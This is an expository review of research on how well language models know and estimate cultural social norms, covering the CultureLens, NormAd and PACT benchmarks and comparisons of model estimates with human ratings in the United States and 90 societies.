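Users and websites sometimes describe a custom wrongly. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) used CultureLens, a benchmark of 9,261 scenarios from the same 75 countries, to test how models handle such errors. For instance, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. According to the benchmark, the host should put it aside and open it later. The model might also read the false claim that people in Indonesia open gifts immediately.

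The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B. Each model chose between two options, then wrote its own advice, which two other models compared with the documented norm. These ranges cover all three models:

| Information besides the situation | Chose the right option | Own advice fitted the norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–78% | 40–52% |
| Country | 76–87% | 58–75% |
| Value | 82–94% | 61–75% |
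| True norm | 86–98% | 76–82% |
| Country and value | 85–96% | 76–89% |
| Country and true norm | 93–98% | 93–96% |
| Country, value and true norm | 95–99.5% | 92–98% |
| Country and false norm | 29–44% | 16–43% |

(The rows with values cover only 3,495 scenarios.)

The models did quite well even when no country was named, so a score of 80% with the country named is weaker evidence of local knowledge than it seems. Without a named country, their advice fitted the norms of English-speaking countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) 22–26 points more often than those of other countries. Naming the country reduced this gap to 7–9 points.

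Arif and colleagues stress that models choose the right behaviour from two options far more often than they recommend it themselves. Guessing may account for most of this gap. When given the country, the three models chose correctly 76%, 84% and 87% of the time. If models pick at random when they don't know a norm, these scores would mean that they knew about 51%, 67% and 75% of the norms. Their own advice fitted the norm 58%, 63% and 75% of the time.

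False norms had a much larger effect. Llama and Gemma abandoned most of the answers they had got right when given only the country, and Qwen abandoned nearly half. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets later words draw on earlier ones. To find out why the models changed their answers, the researchers blocked attention to the false norm while Llama and Gemma answered.

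| Answers that fitted the true norm despite a false claim | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the country alone, nothing blocked | 26% | 18% |
| Right from the country alone, false norm blocked | 89% | 86% |
| Wrong from the country alone, nothing blocked | 7% | 7% |
| Wrong from the country alone, false norm blocked | 14% | 26% |

Arif and colleagues conclude that the false norm overrides the models' knowledge without removing it, because the original answer comes back when the norm is blocked in every layer. But blocking a norm in every layer is almost the same as deleting it from the prompt, so the original answer would be expected to return. It is more informative that blocking the norm in just four of Llama's 32 layers had 73% of the full effect. The models took in true and false norms at the same depth, which suggests that they did little to check a norm before using it.

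The way the researchers presented the claim mattered even more. When they attributed a false norm to a guide to local customs, only 5–8% of the advice still fitted the true norm. When the user expressed doubt about the claim, this rose to 43% for Llama, 60% for Gemma and 91% for Qwen. A model could get the same results without knowing anything about the country, by recommending the opposite of whatever a user doubts. Adding the same doubt to true norms would help to rule this out. There is other evidence that knowledge matters, though, because the best predictor that a model would resist a false norm was that it had answered correctly when given only the country.

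### Knowing a norm and using it

The CultureLens results for false norms are the clearest case of a model not using knowledge it has. The Egyptian chains are another, since GPT-4o could describe local customs in English but seldom did so in Arabic, so training it on more Egyptian texts might not be the most direct remedy.

When NormAd gave models the rule, they no longer had to recall a custom, but they still had to apply the rule to the story or recognise that it didn't apply. The errors that remained are therefore of a different kind. SNIC's results are harder to interpret because its list of norms both reminded models of the norms and removed the ambiguity.

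There is also good evidence that the models lack some of the knowledge they need. When Llama and Gemma had given the wrong advice based on the country alone, blocking the false norm rarely produced the right advice. The researchers also fine-tuned all three models on nearly 6,000 scenarios, but their advice based on the country alone still fitted the norm less than 79% of the time. This training even made the models more likely to follow false norms. Llama's advice resisted false norms 17% of the time before the training and 6% afterwards. Resistance rose to 85% only when the training included false norms and answers that corrected them, and it was just as high for countries left out of the training. Llama had learned to rely less on stated norms in general, and its advice followed true norms 87% of the time, down from 93%.

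These results come from older or fairly small models, and Arif and colleagues note that larger ones may resist false norms more often. The largest of the three models they tested resisted best, but even it accepted the false claim when it seemed to come from a guide.

### One correct answer per country

NormAd and CultureLens are norm-compliance evaluations, tests that score whether a model's judgment or conduct fits a social norm. Both take their norms from the Cultural Atlas, a website that Australian organisations created to inform the public there about other cultures. It draws on interviews with members of each community, and experts check the entries. But Rao and colleagues say it records only the dominant customs of each country. Because both benchmarks rely on it, they would also share any mistakes in it.

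Using one answer per country assumes that the country is the group whose expectations matter. This can fail badly, as in the Indian cases, where a marriage that is acceptable in one village may be forbidden in the next. Using one answer also assumes that most people in the country would give it. To check this second assumption for India, China and South Korea, Rao and colleagues had three graduate students from each country judge 12 stories about their own country. The majority's answer matched the benchmark 92% of the time, but the students agreed with each other only moderately. Taking the majority's answer hid these differences, and three students can't show how common they are in the population.

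Suppose 70 of 100 hosts in Jakarta put presents aside and 30 open them at once. CultureLens would give full marks to a model that always recommends waiting. If a user wrote that people open presents immediately, the benchmark would count this as a false norm, although it might accurately describe the user's own family. Arif and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to resist such claims can dismiss someone describing a real custom of their own community. Their fine-tuned models also became less likely to follow genuine requests from people in the scenarios, such as a guest's request that the host open the present now.

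## Comparisons of model estimates with average human ratings

Comparing a model's estimates with average human ratings of appropriateness shows how large its errors are, whereas a benchmark with one right answer per story treats all wrong answers alike. Researchers have asked models to estimate these averages for the United States and, later, for 90 societies. The models estimated the United States averages very accurately but were much worse at estimating how societies differ from one another.

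### 555 American scenarios

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used the 2023 American survey, which combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios. The survey's 555 participants had each rated 50 scenarios from 0 to 9. The researchers told GPT-4.5 to imagine that a number of Americans had rated a scenario, and to estimate their average rating to two decimals. They asked five times per scenario and averaged the answers.

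GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variance in the average human ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of about .94. The estimates differed from the human averages by 0.68 points on average. Every participant's ratings differed from the group's averages by more than that on average.

They repeated the test with three newer models. Because participants could only answer in whole numbers, they also tried rounding the models' estimates.

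| Model | Average error | Participants with a larger error | Same, with estimates rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

These figures come from the 2025 preprint. In 2026, the journal *Communications AI & Computing* published a version of the study as *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*.

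GPT-5 explained more of the variance than GPT-4.5 (91%), so it was slightly better at telling which scenarios people rate higher, but its average error was larger. Claude Sonnet 4 explained 82% of the variance and often gave the same few numbers, such as 2.35 and 6.75.

The correlations are high partly because the ratings vary widely, as they were between groups of Americans. Still, an average error of less than a point on a ten-point scale is good, and it shows that a system can learn a great deal about American manners without firsthand experience of social situations.

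### Reading in church

The models' largest errors are more informative about how they interpret a situation. These are seven of the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did worst, with the human averages and each model's estimate:

| Scenario | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
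| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Run at a football game | 4.55 | 7.77 | 5.69 | 7.85 | 6.52 |
| Write at a job interview | 4.94 | 7.37 | 7.45 | 1.25 | 8.00 |
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.42 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models took "read in church" to mean reading privately during a service, while participants thought of hymns, prayers and scripture. If so, the models and participants had different scripts in mind but may agree about what people should do in church. Omar and Ruth may also have had different scripts in mind when they heard about Nadia and the plates.

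This explanation fits three of the models but not GPT-5, which rated reading in church too high. GPT-5 may have assumed that the person was reading scripture, while some participants were thinking of a novel. The human average could combine ratings of two different situations. If 60% of participants pictured a hymn book and gave a 9, and the other 40% pictured a novel and gave a 2 or 3, the average would be about 6.4, which is close to the real figure. Claude's 2.35 and GPT-5's 8.05 would then each be roughly right for one group. Whether this happened can't be determined from the average, but a researcher could test it by asking people and models separately about reading a hymn book in church and reading a novel there. Models that rated both accurately would know the norms, and would have misjudged only what people picture when the book isn't specified.

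The researchers offer similar explanations for two other errors. The estimate for mumbling at the movies may be too low because mumbling sounds rude, even though it may be the most considerate way to say something to a friend there. The estimate for kissing at the movies may be too high because films and novels often show couples kissing in cinemas but seldom mention the people sitting behind them. Both explanations are plausible, but Strimling and colleagues describe them as speculative.

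The models often made the same mistakes. On GPT-4.5's ten worst scenarios, the other three models erred in the same direction in 24 of 30 cases. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from .29 to .60. Strimling and colleagues think this may reflect a limit on what a system can learn from text alone. A more ordinary explanation is that the models learned from much of the same text. A little of the overlap must also come from the survey, because every model is measured against the same averages of about 40 ratings each. The errors also vary more between models than such a limit would suggest. Only GPT-4.5 got waving to a friend badly wrong, and GPT-5 was almost exactly right about reading in class, while Claude was off by nearly six points.

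### Why the models beat nearly everyone

Participants gave their own ratings, while the models predicted the average rating, and the researchers scored both by their distance from the average. This gives the models an advantage wherever people disagree. Suppose half the participants rate a scenario 2 and the other half rate it 8. The average is 5, so every participant is 3 points off, while a model that answers 5 is exactly right. Even a model that answers 7 is only 2 points off, which is closer to the average than every participant. If all the participants had answered 5, no model could have scored better than any of them.

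A rough calculation shows how much this matters. With about 40 ratings per scenario, the averages had a typical standard error (their likely distance from the true average) of 0.32. This implies a standard deviation of about 2 points among individual ratings, so an ordinary participant would be about 1.6 points from the average. The average rating of six randomly chosen participants would be only about 0.65 points off, close to GPT-4.5's error. Matching the accuracy of six people's average is a respectable result, but it is a much weaker claim than being more accurate than all 555 participants.

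Strimling and colleagues knew that the tasks differed but defended the comparison. They argue that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they believe the shared norm to be, so each rating is also an estimate of the consensus. If they are right, the spread among participants is error, and the models have less of it. But someone with unusually strict standards may know that most people are more lenient, and a rating of 2 from that person isn't a mistake. The researchers cite work on pluralistic ignorance as support, but it seems to weaken their argument, because in such cases a person's own opinion is a poor guide to what they think the norm is. They suggest that future studies give people and models the same prediction task.

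A blog post, *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025), argues the opposite, calling the game "rigged in favor of humans" because the right answers are whatever humans typically say. This is partly right, since each participant's own rating is part of the average and pulls it slightly towards them. With 40 raters, though, this reduces their error by only a fortieth, far less than the advantage a model gains by aiming for the average. The post also notes that a model can know a norm without being inclined to follow it, which a test of estimates can't detect.

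*A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) reports a fairer comparison. The study asked 2,046 people and 35 models whether they agreed with thousands of statements and whether they thought most other people would. A participant or model scored well by agreeing with the majority and correctly predicting the majority's opinion. Because the answers were yes or no, nobody could gain by choosing something in between. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the people, but 25 of the 35 models scored below the human median.

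These results suggest that the near-perfect percentages in the American study depend heavily on the scoring. They don't overturn that study, because the statements were about common sense in general, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and most of the models were older. The models also gave the same answer to both questions about 90% of the time, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model keeps its own verdict separate from its beliefs about other people's.

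### Two measures of cultural difference

A model could predict average American ratings well but be unable to predict how ratings differ in other countries. Eriksson and colleagues tested this with the 150 scenarios of the Global Study of Everyday Norms. They asked GPT-5 five times to estimate the average rating of each scenario in each of the study's 90 societies. They registered two predictions based on GPT-5's results, then put the same questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

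For any one scenario, such as eating on a bus, a model can misjudge how much societies differ, which of them are stricter, or both. Eriksson and colleagues measure these errors separately. Compression is the standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies divided by that of the survey averages. At a value of 1, the estimates vary as much as the survey averages, and at 0.5 they vary half as much, so a lower value means more compression. Cross-cultural accuracy is the correlation across societies between the estimates and the survey averages.

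Take four invented societies and three invented models:

| | Survey | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | −1.5 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Society B | −0.5 | −0.25 | 1.5 | −0.25 |
| Society C | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.5 | −0.75 |
| Society D | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 1.12 | 0.56 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| Compression | | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cross-cultural accuracy | | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |

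All four columns have a mean of 0, so each standard deviation is the square root of the mean of the squared values. The squares of the survey's four averages are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25. Their mean is 1.25, so the survey's standard deviation is 1.12. Model X's standard deviation is 0.56, so its compression is 0.56 / 1.12 = 0.5.

The correlation is calculated by multiplying each society's survey average by the model's estimate, taking the mean of the four products, and dividing that mean by the product of the two standard deviations. For Model Z, the products are −0.375, 0.125, −0.375 and 1.125, and their mean is 0.125. The standard deviations multiply to 0.625, so the correlation is 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2.

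Hypothetical Model X ranks the societies in the correct order, but its estimates for them are too close together. Model Y's estimates vary by the right amount, but the variation doesn't match the actual differences between societies. Model Z makes both mistakes, and the real models are most like Model Z.

### Results for 90 societies

Eriksson and colleagues calculated both measures for every scenario and averaged them. For each society, they also correlated a model's estimates with the survey averages across the 150 scenarios, much as the American study did.

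| Model | Compression | Cross-cultural accuracy | Correlation across scenarios within a society | Respondents with a larger error than the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | .27 | .86 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | .24 | .83 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | .23 | .83 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | .33 | .87 | 58% |

(The models ran with different reasoning settings, so the table is not a ranking of their abilities.)

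The models can estimate which acts people in a given country mind much more than others, but they are far less accurate at estimating which countries mind a particular act more. Both can be true because countries largely agree on the order of the scenarios. A model that gave every country the same ratings would do well within most countries, even though its estimates would not vary between them.

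The last column shows that the models beat at least 96% of participants in the American study, but between 46% and 82% in the average society of the Global Study. GPT-5.4's results ranged from beating 2% of respondents in some societies to 92% in others. One reason for the lower results is that all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than the respondents did, by between 0.19 and 0.64 points on average. Correlations don't detect this sort of error. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of the 27 EU countries, where Claude captured much of the variation between countries on one outcome even though its estimates were too low overall.

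Survey noise explains little of the models' weak cross-cultural accuracy. Despite the noise, a perfect predictor would have reached an average correlation of about .90. Correcting for the noise and for random variation in the models' answers raises their correlations to between .26 and .40, and raises the compression figures slightly, to between 0.47 and 0.54.

The wording of the prompt doesn't seem to be the cause either. Eriksson and colleagues asked directly how appropriate an act was, and separately tried a scale from 0 to 100, but every model still compressed the differences. When they asked GPT-5 about university students, who made up most of the sample, its estimates correlated at .30 with the students' averages, compared with .28 for the general prompt.

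Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, found that two small models ranked 30 European countries backwards on several attitude questions when the prompt gave the scale only as numbers. Stating what the lowest and highest numbers meant largely fixed this. Eriksson and colleagues' prompts did state these meanings, so their models' low correlations need another explanation.

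### Where the models did better

Cross-cultural accuracy varied a lot between behaviours. GPT-5's average correlation was .62 for kissing, .58 for flirting and .42 for cursing, but only .11 for reading a newspaper and .07 for talking. The order of behaviours by accuracy was nearly the same for the other models. Eriksson and colleagues had noticed that GPT-5 did better on acts that respondents called vulgar, and they registered a prediction that the other models would too. All three did, even after the researchers accounted for how much societies differed on each scenario.

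They suggest that people discuss vulgar behaviour more openly, so text contains more about how cultures differ over it. This fits the idea that text records disapproval better than ordinary conduct. A travel guide might well warn visitors about kissing in public, but few would say how locals feel about reading a newspaper in a restaurant. The finding rests on only 15 behaviours, though, and kissing and flirting differ from the others in ways besides vulgarity.

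The models' errors were also smaller in more developed societies, with correlations between −.52 and −.77. Most of this pattern, and for some models all of it, disappeared once the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied across the scenarios, so it may not mean that the models know rich countries better. The variation in ratings mattered more than the unusualness of the norms. All four models exaggerated the gap between acceptable and unacceptable acts, so they would be expected to make the largest errors where people draw weaker distinctions.

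Another measure uses only each society's difference from the average of all societies. For every point by which a society's survey rating differed from that average, Gemini's estimate moved by 0.44 points for Asian societies and 0.29 for Western ones. The other models also did best on Asian societies. A model can therefore predict a Western country's ratings fairly well without predicting much of how they differ from the average.

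Some errors look like stereotypes. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared the advice of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini with values from the World Values Survey. All three treated Japan as more collectivist than Japanese respondents' answers suggest, perhaps because so much writing describes Japan in traditional terms. Their advice was too individualist for Nigeria and India, the most collectivist countries in the comparison. Errors like these would make the countries look more alike and could also rank them in the wrong order on collectivism.

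Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to estimate ratings from twenty years ago, and compared the estimated changes since then with the changes measured between Gelfand's survey and their own. Claude and both GPT models got the direction of change right for between 46% and 52% of scenarios, and Gemini for 65%. Guessing that everything had become more acceptable would have been right for 56%. Claude and GPT-5 correctly estimated that people now mind headphones less, but without the headphone scenarios, their estimated changes had almost no correlation with the measured ones.

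### Asking in the local language

The prompts were in English, while respondents had answered in their own languages. A model might know more about Turkish manners when someone asks in Turkish. GPT-4o's chains of customs gave some reason to doubt this, since it described Egypt in more specific detail in English than in Arabic. Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios in the local languages of 16 societies:

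| Model | Compression, English | Compression, local language | Cross-cultural accuracy, English | Cross-cultural accuracy, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | .24 | .33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | .15 | .27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | .24 | .29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | .30 | .43 |

Every model improved on both measures, but the correlations rose by only .04 to .12. Claude's estimates ended up varying almost as much as the survey's, but they were hardly better at showing which societies were stricter.

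If a model uses the rating scale differently in each language, asking about each society in a different language could produce variation that has nothing to do with the societies' norms. To check, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Claude's compression rose from 0.41 to 0.74 when all the questions were in Turkish, even though Turkish is the local language in only one of the countries. (These figures leave out variation that didn't recur when the researchers asked again.) Using each country's own language raised the figure to 0.80, but Claude's estimates followed the real differences between societies no more closely than in English. GPT-5.4's and Gemini's estimates followed them somewhat more closely than in English, but the improvement was within the margin of error.

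Algeria and Saudi Arabia offer a cleaner comparison, because respondents in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models recovered the differences between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

### When nobody names a country

Eriksson and colleagues also had the models rate the scenarios without specifying a society, because most people who ask a chatbot about manners probably don't say where they live. They compared these ratings with each model's own estimates for the 90 societies. The closest match for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini was the United States. For Claude it was Australia, with the United States a close second.

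When the researchers compared the models' default answers with each society's actual survey averages, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th closest, depending on the model. By default, a model reproduces its own estimate of American norms, which differs from Americans' survey answers.

Studies of broader values have found similar defaults. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) found that five earlier models' answers were closest to the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. A developer's nationality doesn't seem to change this much. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Chinese and American models both answered questions about morals and values more like American participants than Chinese ones. On one questionnaire, even the Chinese participants' answers were slightly closer to the American average than to the Chinese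 one, but this tendency was much stronger in the models.

### Is compression a mistake?

A forecaster who knows little about a country should keep estimates for it close to the average. For example, someone who has heard only a vague rumour that people in one country are strict about singing on buses would be unwise to predict the lowest rating in the world. A model that estimates differences at half their real size may therefore not have made an error.

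Eriksson and colleagues don't make the argument that follows, which applies a standard result about forecasting to their figures. Suppose a forecaster gets a scenario's average across all societies right, and that the estimates for individual societies have a correlation of *r* with the survey averages. Let *k* be the compression ratio, and measure errors in units of the survey's variance. The average squared error is then

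1 − 2*rk* + *k*², which equals (1 − *r*²) + (*k* − *r*)².

The forecaster can't change the first part without learning more about the societies. The second part is smallest, at zero, when *k* = *r*. The forecast with the least error therefore shrinks the differences in proportion to the correlation. With *r* = .3, which is about what the models achieved, the errors are as follows:

| Compression ratio *k* | Average squared error |
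|---|---|
| 0 (same estimate for every society) | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 0.91 |
| 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 1 (as much variation as the survey) | 1.40 |

By this standard, a ratio below 1 isn't a fault in itself. With correlations as low as the models' (.23 to .33), a model whose estimates varied as much as the survey ratings would be much less accurate than one that gave every society the same number. Surprisingly, the models' estimates still varied too much, with ratios of 0.43 to 0.49. In a scenario with these average values, societies that a model placed one point apart would differ by only about 0.5 to 0.7 points in the survey. Claude's ratio of 0.47 and correlation of .23 would make it no more accurate than always giving the average.

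These calculations use averages over 150 very different scenarios. The models were more accurate where societies differed more, so they probably performed better over all the scenarios together than these averages indicate. The ideal ratio also depends on the behaviour. A forecaster with GPT-5's knowledge should give estimates that vary about 62% as much as the survey ratings for kissing, and about 7% as much for talking. A single average ratio doesn't show whether GPT-5 adjusts in this way.

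Estimates can also be too compressed, as they were for Wang's two small models. Wang had the models answer as individual survey respondents, then averaged the answers by country. When one of them, Qwen, was given only the respondent's country, its estimates had a typical correlation of .52 with the real country averages but varied only 22% as much. More than doubling the estimated differences between countries would have made the estimates more accurate. Wang also predicted each country's answers from its neighbours' average, without a language model. This method ranked the countries about as well as Qwen did, and its errors were less than a third the size of those Qwen made with full profiles of the respondents. The same comparison would be useful for everyday norms, because it would test whether a model can predict more about a country than its location can.

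There is also some evidence that the models aren't being cautious. Within a society, their estimates correlated with the survey at between .83 and .87 across scenarios, so a careful forecaster would have made the differences between scenarios slightly smaller than they really are. The models made them 33% to 58% larger. Claude's estimates also varied much more in other languages without becoming much more accurate. If it had been keeping its estimates close together because it lacked information, it would have had no reason to stop doing so. Eriksson and colleagues say they can't tell whether the models lack knowledge about particular societies, fail to use it in response to the prompts, or have trouble turning it into numbers.

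Whether compression does harm depends on what someone wants to know. A traveller who wants the best single guess about singing on a bus in Algeria is better off with a shrunken estimate. A researcher who compared the model's estimates for all 90 societies would conclude that norms vary only half as much as they do. A model could help both by giving its best guess with a range of plausible values, wide for talking and narrower for kissing.

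## Tests of whether models know where people disagree

A model can estimate an average rating well without being able to predict whether people agree. The two towns both gave Nadia a 3 on average, so to tell them apart a model has to predict what share of people give each answer. Researchers have tested such predictions with etiquette, moral dilemmas and opinion surveys. Models often predict the most common answer correctly but give poor estimates of how many people would answer differently. The results depend heavily on how researchers obtain these estimates from the model.

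### Following a norm or allowing a preference

Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, built a test called PACT around conflicts between a local norm and a personal preference. For example, a guest at a meal in India could either wait for the host to begin or eat while the food is hot. The model has to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference. The norms come from NormAd and from CultureAtlas, a collection based on Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the preferences. The researchers varied the countries, ages and genders of the people involved to produce 318,720 items.

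Models differed in how strictly they applied the norms. On the CultureAtlas items, Llama 3.1 8B allowed the preference 34% of the time and Mistral 7B less than 1%. Most models were more lenient when the other person in the scenario shared the preference. But neither allowing the preference nor applying the norm is simply correct, so these figures mean little without data on what people would choose.

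The researchers therefore recruited 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant read seven of 63 scenarios from NormAd, then said what they would do and what most people in the situation would consider appropriate. The second question measures a normative expectation, which the large surveys of everyday norms did not measure separately. The paper reports 4,098 valid judgments but doesn't explain why this is more than the 2,800 that 200 people would give by answering two questions about each of seven scenarios.

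| Participants from | Would act on the preference | Thought most people would find the preference appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42% | 30% |
| India | 24% | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 24% | 22% |
| United States | 23% | 27% |
| South Africa | 34% | 41% |

Brazilians were more willing to break a norm than they thought others would approve of, while South Africans were less willing. In one scenario, a host in Brazil offers coffee late in the day. Only 20% of the Brazilians would have accepted, but 80% thought accepting was the appropriate thing to do. The table covers scenarios set in many countries, so it describes the participants rather than the norms of their countries. It also can't show pluralistic ignorance, because nobody was asked what they personally considered appropriate.

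One of the American scenarios is almost the same as Nadia's dinner. A guest can either help clear the table or relax, and participants split evenly on both questions.

### More disagreement about home

Participants disagreed most about scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues measured agreement within each scenario and demographic group as the share of people who chose the more common answer.

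| Scenario set in | Would follow the norm | Thought the norm appropriate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own country | 66% | 69% | 80–81% |
| A nearby country | 75% | 78% | 89–91% |
| A distant country | 79% | 74% | 88–89% |

The researchers take this as evidence of pluralism within countries. They also cite psychological research suggesting that people see more variety in their own group than in others, and judge unfamiliar cultures by a simpler picture. Both explanations could be true, because the first would explain why people disagree about their own culture and the second why they agree about unfamiliar ones.

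The survey gives more direct evidence of disagreement about participants' own countries than of agreement about other countries. If about a fifth of participants choose the less common answer about their own country, they disagree about its customs. The agreement about other countries may only show that participants knew little about them. Participants had read in the instructions that one choice followed the local expectation, so someone who had never been to Brazil could accept the survey's description of Brazilian customs. Brazilians had reason to be more sceptical. In one scenario, a friend in a market queue waves the actor ahead, and the supposed custom is to accept, but at most 20% of the Brazilians said they would do so.

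People agreed slightly more about nearby countries than distant ones. If ignorance fully explained their agreement, they should have agreed most about the most distant countries. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the researchers measured distance geographically, and an Indian participant may well know more about dinner in the United States than in Myanmar.

Some of the difference may also come from small groups, which make agreement look higher. If two people answer by tossing coins, the more common answer gets 75% of the responses on average, and with four people it gets 69%. The study has at most about 33 answers to each question per scenario, and the researchers divided these between demographic groups. If the groups were smaller for foreign scenarios, that alone would make agreement about those scenarios look higher. A better test would have equal numbers of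 locals and outsiders judge the same scenarios.

### Four ways to compare a model with people

PACT uses four measures to compare models with the human answers. In this invented example, the percentages are the shares of people, or of a model's answers, that follow the norm:

| | People | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 50% | 100% | 60% | 90% |
| Scenario 2 | 70% | 100% | 70% | 70% |
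| Scenario 3 | 90% | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| Majority match | | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Rate error | | 30 points | 7 points | 27 points |
| Signed gap | | 30 points | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty match | | undefined | 1 | −1 |

Majority match counts the scenarios in which the model's most common answer matches the most common human answer (an even split counts as following the norm). Rate error is the average distance between the model's percentage and the human percentage. The signed gap averages the same differences but keeps their direction, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Uncertainty match is the correlation between how much people agree on each scenario and how consistently the model answers it. This correlation is undefined for Model P because its answers never vary. Model R's answers vary most on the scenario where people agree most.

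These are the results for the real models, with the error averaged over the two questions:

| | Own choice: allows the preference | Norm judgment: allows the preference | Rate error | Rate error with personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 39% | 18% | 9.2 points | 12.8 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14% | 10% | 14.5 points | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 10% | 9.1 points | 10.7 points |
| Mistral 7B | 43% | 9% | 15.8 points | 16.8 points |
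| OLMo 2 7B | 65% | 43% | 27.8 points | 21.7 points |
| Qwen 3 4B | 11% | 3% | 18.8 points | 14.6 points |

(The paper gives GPT-5.4-mini the same errors with personas as Llama, which contradicts its text and is probably a mistake.)

GPT-5.4-mini matched the majority most often, although its rate error was larger than Llama's or DeepSeek's. The published errors without personas equal the difference between each model's overall rate and the overall human rate, which was about 27% for own choices and 25% for norm judgments. Llama's error of only 3 points for questions about its own choice therefore means that it allowed preferences about as often as people did, but not necessarily in the same scenarios. Averaging its errors across individual scenarios would give a larger figure. Without personas, a model gave one fixed answer to each scenario, so its rate was always 0% or 100%. When 80% to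 90% of people agree, even a model that always chose the majority's answer would be off by 10 to 20 points.

The signed gap is misleading for a similar reason. DeepSeek and Mistral both allowed preferences too often in their own choices and too rarely in norm judgments, but these errors nearly cancelled, so the two models scored closest to people on this measure.

GPT-5.4-mini had the best uncertainty match, with a correlation of 0.24, so the variation in its answers accounted for only about 6% of the variation in human agreement. The researchers had turned off the randomness in the models' answers and created variation by assigning personas, such as an older person from India. But across 20 personas, on average, 96% of a model's norm judgments on a scenario were the same, as were 91% of its own choices. With so little variation, a strong correlation was unlikely. Even a perfect predictor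 would also have scored below 1, because the human groups were small.

The order of the options also affected some models' answers. In a separate check, OLMo followed the norm in 42% of its own choices when the norm-following option came first and 88% when it came second. The researchers randomised the order in the main test, which stops this effect from favouring either option but still adds noise.

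The models were often stricter than people about everyday courtesies. In a scenario on an Argentine bus, 73% of participants would have stayed in their seat for comfort, but the models' average was 0%. Participants might have preferred a compromise, such as offering the seat only to someone who looked tired, but PACT allows only two answers. GPT-4o also wrote each preference to conflict with the norm, and a more convincing reason might have persuaded more people to break it. Four annotators found 96% of a sample of preferences plausible, but that doesn't show that people in those countries commonly hold them. Five of the six models compared with people had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the best current models.

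### Three ways to get a distribution

PACT got varied answers by giving the model different personas. Researchers can also measure the distribution of a model's answers more directly. Suppose the question is whether a guest should clear the table, with A for yes and B for no.

1. In repeated sampling, they ask the question many times and count the answers.
2. With token probabilities, they ask once and read off the probabilities that the model gives to "A" and "B" as the next token.
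3. With stated percentages, they ask the model what share of people would choose each answer.

The first two should give similar results if the model answers with a single letter and the program doesn't alter its probabilities. Stated percentages can be quite different, because they are a prediction about people rather than a record of the model's own answers. A model could say that 60% of people would clear the table and still recommend clearing it every time.

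*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) found that how accurately a model estimates the split in people's answers depends heavily on how the estimate is obtained. The paper measured error by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match people's. If people split 60–40 and a model estimates 90–10, the distance is 0.30. For opinions on politics, global issues and books, GPT-4's average error was 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 sample answers in one reply, and 0.550 when the estimate came from its token probabilities. Giving every option an equal share would have produced an error of 0.363. In another test, a model that was told how often a biased coin came up heads could state the figure correctly, but its token probabilities didn't match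 it.

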